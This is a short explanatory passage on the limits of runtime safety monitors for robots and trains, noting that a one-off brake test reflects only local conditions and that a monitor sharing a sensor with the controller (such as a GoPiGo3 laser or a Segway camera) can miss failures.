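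A deliberate test can help, as the short brake test did for the three models. But a brake test shows only how the brakes work at that place and time, so a train that brakes well on clean rails can still slide on leaves a kilometre later.

Other failures stay hidden because the monitor and the controller share a sensor. The GoPiGo3's laser detects about 94% of obstacles under typical indoor conditions. If it misses one, the readings can look like those from an empty corridor, and neither monitor raises an alarm. Similarly, a monitor that checked only the Segway's camera estimate would not have raised an alarm when the vehicle crossed its position limit. Outside a laboratory, without motion capture, a robot would need another independent measurement of its position.
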